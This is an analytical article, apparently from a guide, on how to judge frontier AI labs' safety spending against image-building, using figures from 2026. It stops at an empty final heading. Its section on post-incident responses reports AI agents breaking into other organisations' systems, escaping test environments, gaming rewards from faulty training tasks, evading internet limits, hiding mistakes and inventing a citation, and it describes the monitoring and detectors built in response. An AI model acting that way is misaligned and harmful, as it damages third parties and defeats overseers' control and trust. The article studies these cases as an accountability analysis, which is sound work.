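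Another assumption is that 6% of compute costs 6% of the money. Anthropic rents several kinds of chip from several suppliers, and the chips differ in price and efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how that research organisation estimates labs' computing capacity, illustrates how far compute and cost can diverge. Anthropic reportedly spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's year-end data-centre capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year or different accounting might explain the gap. It also warns that OpenAI may be a biased judge of a rival. If Anthropic's safety researchers mostly use its cheaper chips, their compute costs less than the figures in the table.

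Even if other labs published the share of their compute spending that goes to safety, it would be hard to compare with Anthropic's, because the companies' compute bills cover different things. Anthropic pays for the chips that run Claude when Amazon or Google sells access to it, but before 2026 OpenAI didn't pay for the chips behind Microsoft's equivalent products. Google DeepMind's share would be even harder to compare, since Epoch AI isn't sure how much of DeepMind's computing supports Google's ordinary business.

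Safety's share of spending can also fall while the amount rises. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and nearly four times that a year later. If safety's share of these costs had halved over that year, spending on safety compute would still have risen by about 92%. A critic who reported the smaller share and a company that reported the larger amount would both be telling the truth. The share is the better figure for judging whether a lab's priorities have shifted, while the amount is more useful for judging how much research the lab can do.

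Anthropic's statement about uncertain returns is only weak evidence that some of its safety spending goes beyond what it would spend for commercial reasons. That may be true of a company that can't tell whether such spending will pay off. But these warnings are routine, and Anthropic also says in the same prospectus that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI. Spending that a company hopes to recover from customers could be an ordinary commercial bet.

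Safety measures can delay training or reduce revenue without appearing as spending. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. The company also estimates that between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Blocking those customers sooner would be misuse prevention, not alignment work, but the lost revenue could well exceed the cost of all the safety compute in the table.

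With no official amount available, an unsourced claim that labs spend "5 to 10% of research budgets" on safety circulates online. It should be ignored until someone supplies a source. Anthropic's 6% figure doesn't confirm it, because it covers only compute at one lab in one week. A lab with a $1 billion research budget might spend $800 million on compute and $200 million on staff, with 6% of the compute going to safety. If safety also takes 3% of the staff costs, its share of the whole budget is 5.4%. If it takes 30% of the staff costs, the share is 10.8%. The share of compute is therefore not enough to work out the share of the whole budget.

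### Counting people

Staff costs matter because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute, as Business Today notes, citing Anthropic's own caveats. In Anthropic's monitoring, for example, about 50 high-priority cases a week go to human reviewers, and no measure of compute includes their hours.

The most widely quoted staff count appeared in a Bloomberg Opinion column that Mint republished. After the labs declined to provide figures, the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at those labs.

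Glass.ai interpreted safety broadly. It looked for people who work on aligning AI with human values, on security, and on keeping chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also included "fellows" on temporary contracts and people who took part in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. These choices raise the count, and some of them seem inconsistent with the description of 373 full-time workers. The number who do alignment work must be smaller than the total.

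Three of the labs said the count was too low, but none offered another number. Anthropic said safety was "not siloed into one function" and that the estimate of 119 people at the company "materially understates" how many work on reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also objected, and xAI didn't respond.

Anthropic's objection has some force, because a headcount can miss people who work on safety for only part of their time. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 30 work only on safety and another 200 spend a fifth of their time on it. A search for safety staff would find 30 people, or 3%, but counting by time gives the equivalent of 70 people, or 7%. Saying that safety is everyone's job doesn't settle the matter, because a lab where it was nobody's job would say the same. The lab could easily settle it by publishing the 7% figure and explaining how it was calculated.

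Neither side mentions that people who work on secret projects may keep their profiles vague, which makes them easier to miss, or that people hoping for a career in safety have a reason to put "safety" in their job titles. Dividing Anthropic's 119 by the roughly 5,300 people it employed at the end of September 2026 gives 2.2%, but the column doesn't give the company's headcount at the time of the search, and the company is growing so quickly that the two numbers may be from quite different periods.

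Even a perfect headcount would not measure the staff's resources or authority. A team of 50 with plenty of compute and the power to delay a release may achieve more than a team of 200 with neither. Still, the count puts a useful limit on the labs' claims. If Glass.ai found only a third of the people it should have, the true share would be about 10%, still a small minority.

### Counting publications

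Labs publish a lot of research, which anyone can count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 blog post, covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index since 2023. The blogger gave each title to a language model, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capability or something else. The blogger then classified each item as safety or not safety and used a statistical model to smooth the results into a trend for each company.

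The trends don't match the companies' reputations. Anthropic's share of safety publications fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The blogger concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company is mostly left over from 2023, and suggested that someone judging only by current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. It is hard to tell from a title what a paper does, and work that fits both categories has to be counted in one. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one post changes that year's share by about 17 percentage points. The units also differ, since a company chooses its front-page blog posts partly for publicity, while an index of papers includes routine work too. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share. Anthropic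 puts many of its alignment posts on a separate website, which the count seems to have missed.

Secrecy creates a larger bias. Labs rarely publish research that would help a rival improve its best models, but they lose much less by publishing safety research and may improve their reputation. Suppose a lab finishes 100 projects, 20 on safety and 80 on capability, and publishes 12 of the safety projects and 4 of the others. Safety would then make up 75% of its publications but only 20% of its projects.

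The next year the lab does the same mix of work, but its product teams start writing about what they have built, and the lab publishes 20 capability projects instead of 4. Safety's share of publications falls from 75% to 37.5%, though its share of the work hasn't changed. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. The blogger acknowledges that the teams behind products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, may simply have become more vocal.

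In general, if safety is a share *w* of the work, and the lab publishes a fraction *a* of its safety projects and *b* of everything else, then

Safety's share of publications = *wa* ÷ (*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*)

Outsiders can calculate what share of a lab's publications is about alignment, but to work out what share of its research is about alignment, they would need to know the rates at which the lab publishes its alignment work and its other work. The two shares would be equal only if those rates were the same, and no commercial lab has much reason to publish both kinds of work at the same rate.

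Publication counts are a poor guide to how a lab divides its resources. They are better for comparing kinds of safety research, as Delaney and colleagues did with their 80 papers. Secrecy affects those comparisons too, but a lab has less reason to hide an alignment method than how it will train its next model. Counts can also show that a subject has received some attention.

### Advertising and lobbying

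Accountants and election officials often record quite precisely how much a lab spends on its reputation, but their records don't show how the spending affected it.

Comparing Anthropic's $147 million advertising bill for 2025 with its $356 million to $537 million of safety compute doesn't show whether it spends more on safety or on its image. The advertising figure covers all of 2025, while the compute figures cover only half of 2026. Most of the advertising may also have had nothing to do with safety, and a safety study released with a good film can improve the lab's image without adding to the advertising bill.

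Advertising figures are harder to interpret for labs inside larger companies. Google's total would include campaigns for phones and search, and even a complete record of its advertisements for AI products would mix claims about safety with claims about speed and price. To measure safety advertising, an outsider would have to collect the advertisements and read them.

In the United States, organisations that spend more than a modest amount on lobbying the federal government must file quarterly reports that give the total spent and list the issues raised, but they don't have to say which side they took. Two labs could each spend $1 million lobbying Congress on compulsory safety tests, one for and one against, and file nearly identical reports. Two labs with the same activities can also report different totals, because companies can choose between the lobbying law's definition of lobbying and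 a broader one from tax law, which includes attempts to influence state legislation and appeals to the public.

Comparing the filing with the text of the bill and the changes the lab requested helps to classify lobbying. Asking for a rule that the lab would find expensive to obey is more credible than asking for one it already follows. Neither kind of lobbying is alignment work, since the money doesn't change or test a model, though a good law could lead every lab to do more alignment work.

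### Political donations in 2026

Political money is easy to misread because companies, their executives, their employees and outside groups all give it, and they often disagree with one another. Anthropic (2026) announced in July a second $20 million gift of its own to Public First Action, a nonpartisan group that promotes AI safeguards, bringing its total since February to $40 million. The company says the group can't use either gift to influence the election of a candidate.

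*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that groups and individual donors in the wider safety movement have spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races in the current election cycle, including donations from researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood, a safety research organisation. On the other side, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology executives and investors, has supported more than 40 candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to the fund, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

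| Whose money | Amount | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $40 million | Gifts to Public First Action, not for candidates' elections |
| Safety groups and individual donors | $48 million | Spending on races this cycle |
| Guardrails Alliance, a safety group that tech workers back | $11.7 million | Money raised, from the group whose giving the $48 million includes |
| Greg Brockman | $25 million | A donation he planned and then withdrew |
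| Leading the Future | More than $31 million | Money still in hand at the end of June |

These amounts can't be meaningfully added together, because the table puts gifts, spending, fundraising, a cancelled plan and a bank balance in the same column. For example, the figures don't show that the safety side is outspending its opponents by $48 million to $31 million, because the $31 million is what Leading the Future had left. Curi does report that supporters of faster AI development have spent less than their opponents expected. She doesn't name who compiled the $48 million figure, which is a reason to treat it as approximate.

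If the restriction on Anthropic's gifts holds, none of its $40 million should be in the $48 million. But a restricted gift can still free a group's other money for elections. Suppose a group had planned to spend $10 million of unrestricted funds on public education. A restricted gift that pays for the education instead would let the group spend the $10 million on elections, if that is legal, without the donor breaking its promise.

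None of the $40 million is alignment spending, but only part of it should count as public-relations spending. The gifts' most important effect is on laws and on what people believe about AI. Anthropic says it wants governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims and to slow or block dangerous releases, under rules that would bind Anthropic too. The gifts also improve the company's image, helped by an announcement that describes Anthropic's own policy framework as the strongest that any frontier lab or policymaker has proposed. The two gifts total more than the company's $33 million advertising bill for 2024, so a reader who looked only at advertising would miss a large part of what Anthropic spends on persuading people.

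Employees' donations don't belong in a lab's total unless there is evidence that the lab arranged them. Curi describes researchers whose political priorities sometimes differ from those of the companies they work for. At OpenAI, for example, one researcher has given to the side that wants more regulation, while the president planned to give another $25 million to a fund that side opposes. Adding the two together as "OpenAI's political spending" would produce a total that wouldn't reflect either person's aims or the company's. Many safety groups also receive money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy with close ties to AI executives, particularly at Anthropic, but those ties don't make its grants the company's spending.

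## Judging what a lab announces after an accident

Annual figures come too late for someone who has to judge a lab in the weeks after an accident. All that person has is the lab's own list of measures, such as a pause in training or a transfer of staff. Six questions help to judge each item:

1. Does it address the cause of the accident?
2. Is it new, or was the lab already doing it under another name?
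3. What does the lab give up?
4. Could the lab quietly reverse it?
5. Can an outsider check it?
6. Is it still in place a year later?

Readers can practise on several announcements from 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had entered three organisations' systems during tests. Google and Meta reported similar cases. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* notes that these intrusions have had no significant consequences so far, so they count as small accidents.

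### Good work on the wrong problem

In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped building most new features. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its internal security played no part in the July cases, which happened in another company's test environment. It also admits that the security drive had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. The engineers may well have prevented something else, such as the theft of a model, but their work didn't address the cause of this accident.

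The tests that Anthropic halted are a better fit. It stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Before restarting, it built a detector that blocks a model's attempt to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed.

Those steps deal with the environment. Anthropic also blames two faults in the models: they may have explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. A better-sealed environment fixes neither fault, so the company looked at reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. If a task is badly designed, the model can earn the reward by cheating.

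Anthropic tested the effect of faulty tasks by training a large model on 80 practice tasks that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Neither the same model before the extra training nor several models that Anthropic sells misbehaved as much. Removing faulty tasks is therefore a plausible way to fix the cause. However, the evidence comes from Anthropic itself, and a language model simulated the systems under attack. Anthropic claims only that faulty tasks were probably part of the reason for what happened in July.

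OpenAI admitted that it had never monitored the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's post of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes a much wider monitoring system. It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol, a recent OpenAI model, use tools. If the system raises its most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the work.

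This closely fits the cause of the accident, and it counts as alignment work because it helps OpenAI find out whether its models act as intended. The post also describes stricter isolation and new training. The isolation limits what a misbehaving agent can reach without changing what it tries to do, while the training is meant to change the behaviour itself.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest training run under the new requirements, but in September it paused again. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* attributes the second pause to a series of security breaches, including one in which an agent in training got past the limits on its internet access. The August repair was evidently incomplete, though that doesn't make it a sham. A second accident of the same kind is probably the best evidence outsiders will get about how well a lab fixed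 the first.

### Work that was already under way

Readers can easily get the order of events wrong. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the 150 engineers while covering changes after the incidents, and says that Anthropic "is reallocating resources toward model security". But the move began in April, as Fortune (2026) reported the next day, and by early summer most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. The move can't have been a response to something the company disclosed at the end of July.

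The April date is a reason not to credit the move as a response, but it makes the move better evidence of motive, because no public accident was forcing Anthropic to act. The same is true of two other episodes the company describes. In February it threw away three days of training after noticing that a model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems during that time. Outsiders have only the company's word for these episodes, from a post it wrote when it badly needed good news.

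An existing OpenAI rule already required part of its response. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's preparedness framework, a safety policy from 2023, required it to slow work on Astra, a model that might have had dangerous hacking abilities. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. On 18 August Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". A lab deserves credit for following its own rule when that is inconvenient, arguably more than for making a new promise. But the slowdown shouldn't be counted among the things the lab did because of the accident.

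The investigation of the break-in is a similar case. Experts told Fortune that its computing probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. In an earlier story, Fortune (2026) cautioned that OpenAI may have taken the compute from its existing research budget rather than adding to it. Fortune also noted that breaking into a company is a felony when a person does it, and that the law on AI agents is unclear. OpenAI's lawyers would presumably have wanted an investigation whatever the safety team thought.

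Staff transfers can also leave the total number of people working on safety unchanged. If a lab moves 40 people from interpretability to monitoring, it can truthfully announce 40 more people on monitoring. Anthropic's November announcement is more informative because it names the teams that lost people. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from teams that train and run models, and that more than 100 others were following. Many of the earlier 150 engineers had probably gone back to their old jobs months before, so a combined total of about 300 would probably be too high.

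### The price of a pause

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and says tightening its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but its post gives no amount. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company later said its September pause had also put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A lab that wants credit for a sacrifice could say how many chip-hours of training it lost, or how many weeks its next model will be delayed.

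OpenAI did publish one number. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, where inference means running a model to produce answers or actions. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, omits that the 20% applies only to monitored inference. If a lab uses 100 units of compute, and 30 of them go on inference that it monitors, the monitoring uses another 6 units, or 6% of the original total. That is still a serious expense, and unlike a pause it continues for as long as the lab trains models this way.

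OpenAI also reportedly told MIT Technology Review that it had moved 5 to 10% of its compute to safety. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, likewise describes a shift of resources towards safety, but OpenAI's August post doesn't include the percentage, so the figure is best treated as unconfirmed. Even if it is right, how much OpenAI gave up depends on where the compute came from and how long it was moved for. Many chips are idle while training is paused, so a lab gives up almost nothing by lending them to alignment researchers for a fortnight, but it would give up a great deal by taking the same share from a training run for a year.

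It is easier to estimate what Anthropic gave up with its announcement of 30 November. The company postponed training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Money isn't the main loss, since thezvi notes that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The delay might temporarily increase its income. Anthropic has told investors that it can direct its compute to any use and that demand has historically exceeded what it could supply, so some of the chips intended for the training run could serve paying customers in the meantime.

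Anthropic risks its position by pausing for six weeks. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, six weeks is half its lead. The net delay should be shorter, though. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time.

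Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that hadn't met its standards, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. The delay could immediately cost it sales. The 100 or so additional staff are only about 2% of the workforce, but they include some senior technical leaders, whose absence would affect a training project.

The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so it can't have helped sell shares in the offering, though it could still impress customers and legislators. Six weeks is a short delay, but Anthropic announced it without waiting for its rivals to slow down. That fits poorly with thezvi's reading of the prospectus, in which Anthropic would not slow down unless its rivals did.

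### Taking the compute from customers or from research

A lab that uses more compute for safety has to take it from something else. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates how much the source matters. He models a single lab during a "takeoff period", in which AI advances from automating programmers' work to outperforming top human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months. The lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

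Safety research produces knowledge that lowers every later risk. Slowing capability research gives the lab more time to build that knowledge before models gain dangerous abilities, but it also means spending longer with models that are already risky. If the lab takes compute from customers instead of from capability research, models gain new abilities on the original schedule and customers get worse service in the meantime.

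Customers lose in both cases, because slower research delays the better models they would have bought. It also delays the end of capability research, which would free its half of the compute for other uses. Gan therefore compares the two options by how much risk each removes per unit of service that customers lose.

| How customers fare after the takeoff period | Risk removed by taking compute from customers | Risk removed by taking compute from research |
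|---|---|---|
| They can use all the freed compute | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| They can use none of the freed compute | 0.084 | 0.111 |

If customers can use the freed compute, delay is expensive and they are the cheaper source. If they can't, delay costs them little and capability research should contribute too. The two options break even when customers end up with 63.5% of the lab's compute after the takeoff period. (The risk in the table is cumulative hazard, *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*^(−*H*).)

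Gan also calculates how much risk would fall if customers lost 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. Spread evenly, this sacrifice would raise safety's share of compute from 5% to nearly 15%. Making more of the sacrifice early works better, because early knowledge reduces all the later risks. This would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. In both cases *H* falls by roughly half.

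The 51% is not a forecast. Gan says his results aren't estimates and follow from judgements like the 75%, which comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, and that the lab obeys a regulator who can see how it uses its compute. In his model, half of the safety learning at the starting allocation would happen even without dedicated compute.

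The model is more useful for interpreting announcements. It assumes strongly diminishing returns to safety compute, so doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. By the same formula, moving another 5 to 10% of all compute to safety, as OpenAI reportedly did, would speed up learning by 21% to 37%. Cuts to capability research also have a smaller effect than they suggest. A lab that halved that research's share of compute would finish only 4.1 months late, partly because its total compute keeps growing.

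The source of the compute matters most to someone who worries about how soon dangerous abilities will arrive. "We doubled our safety compute" could mean that the lab took compute from training, which delays the next model, or from serving customers, who then wait longer for answers while the model arrives on the same day. OpenAI's pauses clearly reduced capability research. Anthropic moved staff from product teams, which stopped adding features, and researchers from model training. Gan's model, however, covers chips and not engineers.

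Gan calculates from one lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If capability research takes more than about 64%, it is the cheaper source of compute even when customers could use everything it frees. But the 73% also includes safety research and any other internal use of the lab's models. If those take more than nine percentage points, capability research falls below 64%, and which source is cheaper again depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use.

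### Promises that a lab can take back

A lab can drop a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its 2023 pledge to pause. It kept a duty to delay only when it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. According to Security Careers Help, a careers site relaying a report in TIME, Anthropic also promised to be more open about risks and to match or surpass its rivals' safety efforts.

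Anthropic's reasons for the change were competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation, according to the newsletter TBPN Digest (2026). These reasons have some merit, because pausing alone could leave the most capable models to less careful companies. But Anthropic also had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and no federal law bound them then either. The promise was therefore likely to become uncomfortable even if those conditions stayed the same.

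The new condition is also much easier to avoid. Anthropic decides for itself whether it is the leader, and a lab in second place has no duty to pause. If three labs adopted the same rule and each judged itself to be second, none would have to pause.

At least the February change was public, and reporters wrote about it at once. An earlier change attracted less notice. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes Anthropic's 2023 promise to define one level of precautions, ASL-4, before reaching the level below it, ASL-3. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model at ASL-3 without setting out the detailed warning signs for ASL-4 that it had promised. The main list of changes on its website omitted the dropped promise, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later that its current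 policy did define the abilities that would trigger ASL-4.

A reader can guard against this fairly cheaply by saving a copy of the promise on the day the lab makes it.

The measures of 2026 vary in how easily the labs could drop them. OpenAI could cut the coverage of its monitoring to save compute without outsiders noticing. Anthropic would find it harder to abandon its rules for outside testers unnoticed, because the testers have copies. The 14-day wait it announced in November is weaker. The company is only experimenting with it for now, and it applies to using a newly trained model to help develop a more powerful one. Amodei wants a mandatory wait for all labs that starts at 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long as his own company's.

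A lab that makes a weak promise may still behave well. Nine months after giving up its pledge to pause, Anthropic delayed its next model, and it says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January. Outsiders couldn't have predicted the delay from Anthropic's policy and can't rely on it happening again.

### What outsiders could see

Only the lab can see most of these measures. In mid-August Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause. On 31 August the company disclosed that it had stopped higher-risk parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. The two statements may be compatible if the first was about pausing all training. Still, anyone who compared the labs on 20 August would have concluded that only OpenAI had interrupted its training.

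OpenAI began a pause in September, but Webtekno reported after the November announcements that it was unclear whether the pause had ended. Outsiders could check a pause more easily if the lab published the start date, the end date and a list of what had stopped.

The company's reports on unexpected behaviour are more helpful, since they give outsiders facts they wouldn't otherwise have. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI described failures in a model built for long tasks that the company's existing tests hadn't caught. It paused internal access to the model and used the failures to build new tests. A report like that describes real alignment work and is also good publicity.

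In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents from the previous six months, including cases where models hid mistakes and one where a model invented a citation. Scripps News notes that the company's new system for reporting incidents is voluntary because the industry has no common standard. OpenAI therefore decides what counts as an incident. The six it disclosed could be everything it found or a small selection from hundreds. Anthropic's July disclosure gave a better sense of scale because the company said it found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs.

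What prompted the disclosure also matters. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed intrusions by its Gemini model in September, about four months after they happened and after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. A lab that reports an accident before any journalist asks gives up the chance that nobody would find out.

Some new measures are harder to check than they sound. OpenAI proposes to publish its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and to base shared safety thresholds on it. But outsiders can't reproduce the published figures because they come from OpenAI's private computer code, and its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to admit outside evaluators, who could check much of what the public can't.

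The table applies the tests to the main responses. It is too early to apply the sixth test, so the last column lists what to look for later.

| Response | Fits the cause? | New? | What the lab gives up | Easy to reverse quietly? | Can outsiders check? | What to look for a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Indirectly, by allowing time for repairs | Partly | Weeks of research | Yes | Barely | Repairs still in use |
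| OpenAI's wider monitoring | Yes | Yes | About 20% of the inference compute it watches | Yes | No | The same coverage |
| OpenAI's incident reports | Only where they lead to repairs | Yes | Some reputation | Yes, by omitting incidents | Only what it publishes | Reports in a quiet year |
| OpenAI's reported 5 to 10% of compute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No | The share at that date |
| Anthropic's halted tests | Yes | Yes | Weeks of testing | Less easily, since testers know the rules | Testers can | Rules still in force |
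| Anthropic's 150 engineers | No | No, they began in April | Most new features for a time | Temporary from the start | No | Security gains that lasted |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | A precaution, by its own account | Yes | Part of its lead | Yes | Barely | Later models delayed too |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A precaution | Yes | Up to 14 days a model | Yes | No | A firm rule |
| Anthropic's 100 extra staff | A precaution | Yes | Work on new models | Yes | Barely | People still in those jobs |

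A measure that has nothing to do with the cause of the accident isn't a repair, even if it has good answers in the other columns. Adding up the good answers in each row would therefore be a mistake. OpenAI's monitoring does poorly on two of the questions, since the company could quietly cut it back and outsiders can't check it. It may still be the most useful measure on the list, because it directly targets what went wrong. An advertisement would do rather well on the questions about novelty and checking without addressing the cause.

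### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

A year is long enough for the press to lose interest, so the sixth test is the hardest to pass for a lab that is spending only for show. Outsiders had an unusually clear chance to apply it to OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years.

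By May 2024 the team's leaders had resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never fulfilled the commitment. Its sources said the company turned down the team's requests for compute, which held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Fortune. The sources were anonymous and may have had grievances, but one of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

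The pledge was weaker than the headline number suggested, because it covered a fifth of only the compute secured by mid-2023, and a growing lab soon has far more. Suppose the lab had secured 100 units and so had promised the team 20. If it used 50 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 750 units over the four years. Even if the lab kept its promise, the team's 20 units would be less than 3% of that total.

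The pledge also had no published timetable. When the team asked for compute in the first year, OpenAI could refuse without clearly breaking the pledge, because three years remained. A promise of five units a year would have meant less compute in the first year than many people expected, but outsiders could have asked about it after twelve months.

Departures were the first public sign of trouble in 2024, and they are worth watching again. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other people who had led safety or alignment work there had recently left. People leave jobs for many reasons, and Helen Toner, a former board member who has criticized the company, still called the August pause a positive sign. But someone senior needs to defend the compute budget for new monitoring when a product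 team wants the same chips.

The four years end in July 2027, a month before the first anniversary of the August measures. OpenAI could answer both questions together by publishing how many chip-hours its alignment researchers have had since 2023 and how much of its training the new monitoring still covers.

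## Designing accounts that separate the two

To publish its alignment chip-hours since 2023, OpenAI would have to decide what counts as alignment, and it could choose the definition that gave the most flattering total. Accountants have dealt with similar problems. American charities have to report spending on charitable work separately from fundraising, and large European companies have to report how much of their spending is environmentally sustainable. Both systems have well-known faults, but labs could borrow parts of each.

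### What company accounts already show

American accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development cost and total advertising cost each year. A new standard, ASU 2024-03, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board issued on 4 November 2024, will add some detail. EY (2024) explains that a public company will have to disclose how much of each relevant line of its income statement went on purchases of inventory, employee pay, depreciation and a few similar items, and describe the rest in words. It must also disclose its total selling expenses and how it defines them. Forvis Mazars' *Details on FASB's New Public Company Expense Disclosures* lists research and development among the lines that companies may have to split in this way.

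The standard applies to annual reports for financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, and to interim reports in financial years beginning after 15 December 2027. The board amended the original wording because it could have led a company whose year doesn't end in December to start with an interim report, according to Deloitte's *FASB Proposes Clarification to Effective Date of ASU* (2024). The first figures from a company that reports by calendar year, as Anthropic does, will therefore cover 2027 and probably appear early in 2028. Private companies are generally exempt, though RSM's *Disaggregation of income statement expenses* (2024) advises those planning a share offering to learn the requirements early.

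None of this will show what the money was for. Deloitte's *FASB Issues Final Standard on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)* explains that the standard leaves the lines of the income statement as they are and only splits some of them in the notes. One team at a lab might spend $2 million on pay and $3 million on rented chips to find out whether a model sabotages code, while another spends the same amounts on making the model write code faster. Both teams' costs go into research and development, and their pay goes into the same figure in the notes. If the lab cancelled the sabotage study and gave the money to the other team, every number in its accounts would stay the same.

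The new detail may be least helpful for labs' largest expense, rented compute. The standard doesn't list it as a kind of expense, so much of it could end up in the remainder. The advertising total is also incomplete. If a safety researcher spends a month preparing a demonstration for journalists, her salary will probably still count as research.

### How charities divide their costs

American charities already report both what they bought and what it was for. Their annual tax return, Form 990, includes a table that lists more than 20 kinds of expense, such as salaries and travel, and divides each into columns for programmes (the charity's actual work), fundraising and administration. Accounting rules now require similar reporting in charities' financial statements (Ling and Roberts, 2024, *Identical ratios*). A lab could use the same layout, with alignment and communications among the columns.

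Joint costs are the hard part for charities too. A charity might send parents a letter that explains how to spot drug abuse and also asks for a donation. Donors prefer charities that spend a high share of their money on programmes, so the charity would like to count the postage as programme spending. A 1998 rule from the American accountants' professional body allows this only if the mailing passes tests of purpose, audience and content. *How To Report A Joint Activity* (Capin and Tanenbaum, 1998) explains how the tests work.

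To pass the purpose test, the charity must be trying to do more than raise money. It fails automatically if most of anyone's fee for working on the mailing depends on how much the mailing raises. Otherwise, it passes automatically if the charity also does the same programme work without asking for money, in the same medium and on a similar or larger scale. If neither rule applies, the charity has to weigh the other evidence it has.

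The audience test is about why the charity chose its recipients. If they include past donors, or people picked because they seemed likely to give, the charity has to show that it also chose them because they could use the information. The content test requires a call to action other than giving money, such as asking parents to talk to their children about drugs, and telling people about the charity's cause doesn't count as one.

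If the mailing passes all three tests, the charity counts an educational pamphlet as programme work and the donation card as fundraising, and splits the postage between them. If it fails any test, the charity counts the whole cost as fundraising, including the pamphlet. Journal of Accountancy's *How NFPs should allocate joint costs* (2014) gives the example of an anti-drug charity whose mailing passes when it goes to the parents of all junior high school students, but fails when the same materials go to a list of past donors.

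### A safety campaign under the charity rule

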